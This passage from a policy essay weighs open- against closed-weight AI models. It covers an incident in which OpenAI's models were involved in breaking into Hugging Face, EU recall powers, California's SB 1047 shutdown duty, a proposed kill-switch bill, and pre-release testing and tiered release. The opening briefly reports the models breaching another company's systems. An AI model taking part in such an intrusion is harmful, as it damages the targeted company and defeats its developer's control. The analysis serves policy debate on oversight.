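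OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its own models were involved (Fortune, 2026). This supports the signatories' point that closed models are not inherently safe, because the models broke into another company even though OpenAI had kept their weights private. OpenAI was at least able to secure its test environment afterwards.

The case for open weights in defence is good but narrower than its advocates made it sound. GLM-5.2 helped to reconstruct the attack but did not prevent it. A closed developer can also avoid such refusals by vetting defenders in advance. OpenAI later admitted Hugging Face to its programme of trusted access for cyber defence, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. But a victim may not have time to be vetted, and vetting doesn't help a company that can't send its passwords elsewhere. Hugging Face advised other defenders to have a capable model ready on their own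 machines before an attack, but added that this was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models.

The incident also doesn't show whether attackers or defenders gain more from wide access, since GLM-5.2 would have been just as available to an attacker. Hugging Face was helped most by being able to close both flaws within days of finding them, as software defenders often can. Nobody can protect a population against a new virus that quickly, so the incident doesn't weaken Amodei's worry about biology.

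AISI puts the gap between closed and open-weight models at 4 to 7 months, and treats it as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to find and fix flaws before anyone can download a model of similar ability. This helps only defenders who have that access, and the gap has been shrinking.

### What a law can recall

The European Union has gone furthest in giving a government the power to order a recall. Under Article 93 of its AI Act, the European Commission can request that the developer of a general-purpose model restrict, withdraw or recall it. The Commission may first open talks with the developer, who can offer binding commitments instead. If the developer ignores the request, Article 101 allows a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act set August 2026 as the start date for those fines.

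This is enough for a closed model, but a fine can't make a developer recover copies of weights it has published. The Commission could then pursue the larger hosts in Europe, though only one at a time.

California's legislature faced the same problem in 2024. Its bill SB 1047 would have required developers of the most expensive models to be able to perform a "full shutdown". Critics objected that nobody who published weights could comply, so legislators limited the duty to copies that the developer controls. This made the bill workable but exempted the copies that are hardest to stop. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, partly because it singled out models by size and cost instead of by how people used them.

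After the Hugging Face attack, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran revived the idea in Congress. Their AI Kill Switch Act, introduced on 23 July 2026, would, among other things, require large developers to be able to throttle their systems. This requirement would presumably run into the same difficulty with published weights as SB 1047.

American officials have put more effort into discouraging the use of Chinese models. By mid-October, Zhou notes, the government had not added their developers to the Entity List over distillation. A House bill introduced on 1 October would stop federal agencies from buying Chinese models or software built on them. A proposed section of the Senate's defence bill would do the same for the Pentagon and also cover models derived from Chinese ones by fine-tuning, distillation, quantization or merging, so enforcing it would require reliable ways to tell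 whether a model was derived from a Chinese one.

In November officials were considering a milder measure. Companies such as Airbnb, which uses Alibaba's Qwen for customer service, would have to state on their websites that they use Chinese models, according to a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *Donald Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. Officials hoped this would embarrass companies without a new restriction. Alibaba might well lose some customers, but the rule would do nothing about misuse, because people who plan to misuse a model wouldn't disclose that they use it.

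### Testing before release

None of these laws can retrieve a published file, so the useful time to act is before publication. Khawam (2026) similarly argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work if governments apply them at the right chokepoints.

The United States has set up pre-release tests that exclude open-weight models. President Trump signed an order on AI security in June, and on 4 August the White House showed companies a framework for voluntary testing. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cites three people familiar with the policy who said it would not apply to open-weight models. *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (Xinhua, 2026) adds that the framework covers closed American models with "the most advanced" hacking abilities and gives the government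 access to them for up to 30 days before release. It also reports that the government might review open-weight models later if their abilities jump.

The rationale for the exemption is that open-weight models trail the closed ones, and testing costs money that small developers may not have. But "most advanced" is a relative standard that rises with every closed release. An open-weight model that stays five months behind will never be the most advanced, even if it can do everything that led the government to test a closed model five months earlier. A fixed threshold would avoid this, as would Amodei's version, which exempts insufficiently capable models whether or not they are open.

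Europe asks more of open-weight developers, though its code of practice is voluntary. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) explains that the EU code recommends the same core safety measures before release for open and closed models. Because developers can't easily monitor open-weight models after release, the code emphasizes safeguards before release and clear warnings to users. China's 2023 rules for generative AI also cover both kinds of model, but they deal mainly with content control, intellectual property and users' rights, and much less with dangerous capabilities.

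### Tiered and staged release

Özcan and colleagues want to replace the choice between open and closed with several levels of access, and let a model become more open only as its developer shows that this is safe. Most models would stay freely downloadable, and existing ones would not have to be withdrawn. If a model passes a danger threshold but is valuable to science, only vetted researchers could download the weights, as medical databases such as UK Biobank already vet the people who use their records. Others could run experiments on the model in a sandbox, a controlled environment that doesn't give them the weights. Some models might never be safe enough for any of these levels. Government institutes such as AISI would develop the thresholds and the tests.

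Vetted downloads have already failed once. Meta vetted applicants for LLaMA, and the weights still leaked about a week after Meta announced the model. A developer could vet more strictly and admit fewer people, but a single leak would still be permanent. The sandbox is safer because the file never leaves the developer, though researchers give up some of the freedom that makes weights useful to them. It also costs money, as Özcan and colleagues acknowledge, because it needs staff and servers for as long as anyone uses it.

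Meta already has tiers of a sort. It sells access to Muse Wonder, publishes Muse Spark Open with conditions and releases Muse Glimmer with almost none. But a company can arrive at this arrangement for commercial reasons alone, and then what sells will determine which tier each model goes in. If a dangerous model were a poor product, nothing in that arrangement would keep it private.

Staged release is also common now, for similar reasons. RedMonk finds that developers used to delay publishing weights mostly for safety reviews, and now do so mostly for commercial reasons. Chinese developers typically publish weights 10 to 14 days after launching a model, while American developers often take 100 days or more, if they publish them at all.

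Those days could be used for testing, but two weeks is not long. AISI and its American counterpart took seven of the eleven days between K3's launch and the release of its weights to publish an assessment, which they called preliminary. The American framework gives the government up to 30 days with a closed model, which its developer can still withdraw. At least as long would be reasonable for a model that nobody can withdraw. A month's delay would do little harm to an open-weight developer, which could keep charging for access in the meantime. But Washington can't impose a waiting period on Moonshot. Amodei thinks China might agree to global testing because it too has reason to fear biological weapons. Without Chinese agreement, a rule would delay Meta and Amazon but not the strongest open-weight models.
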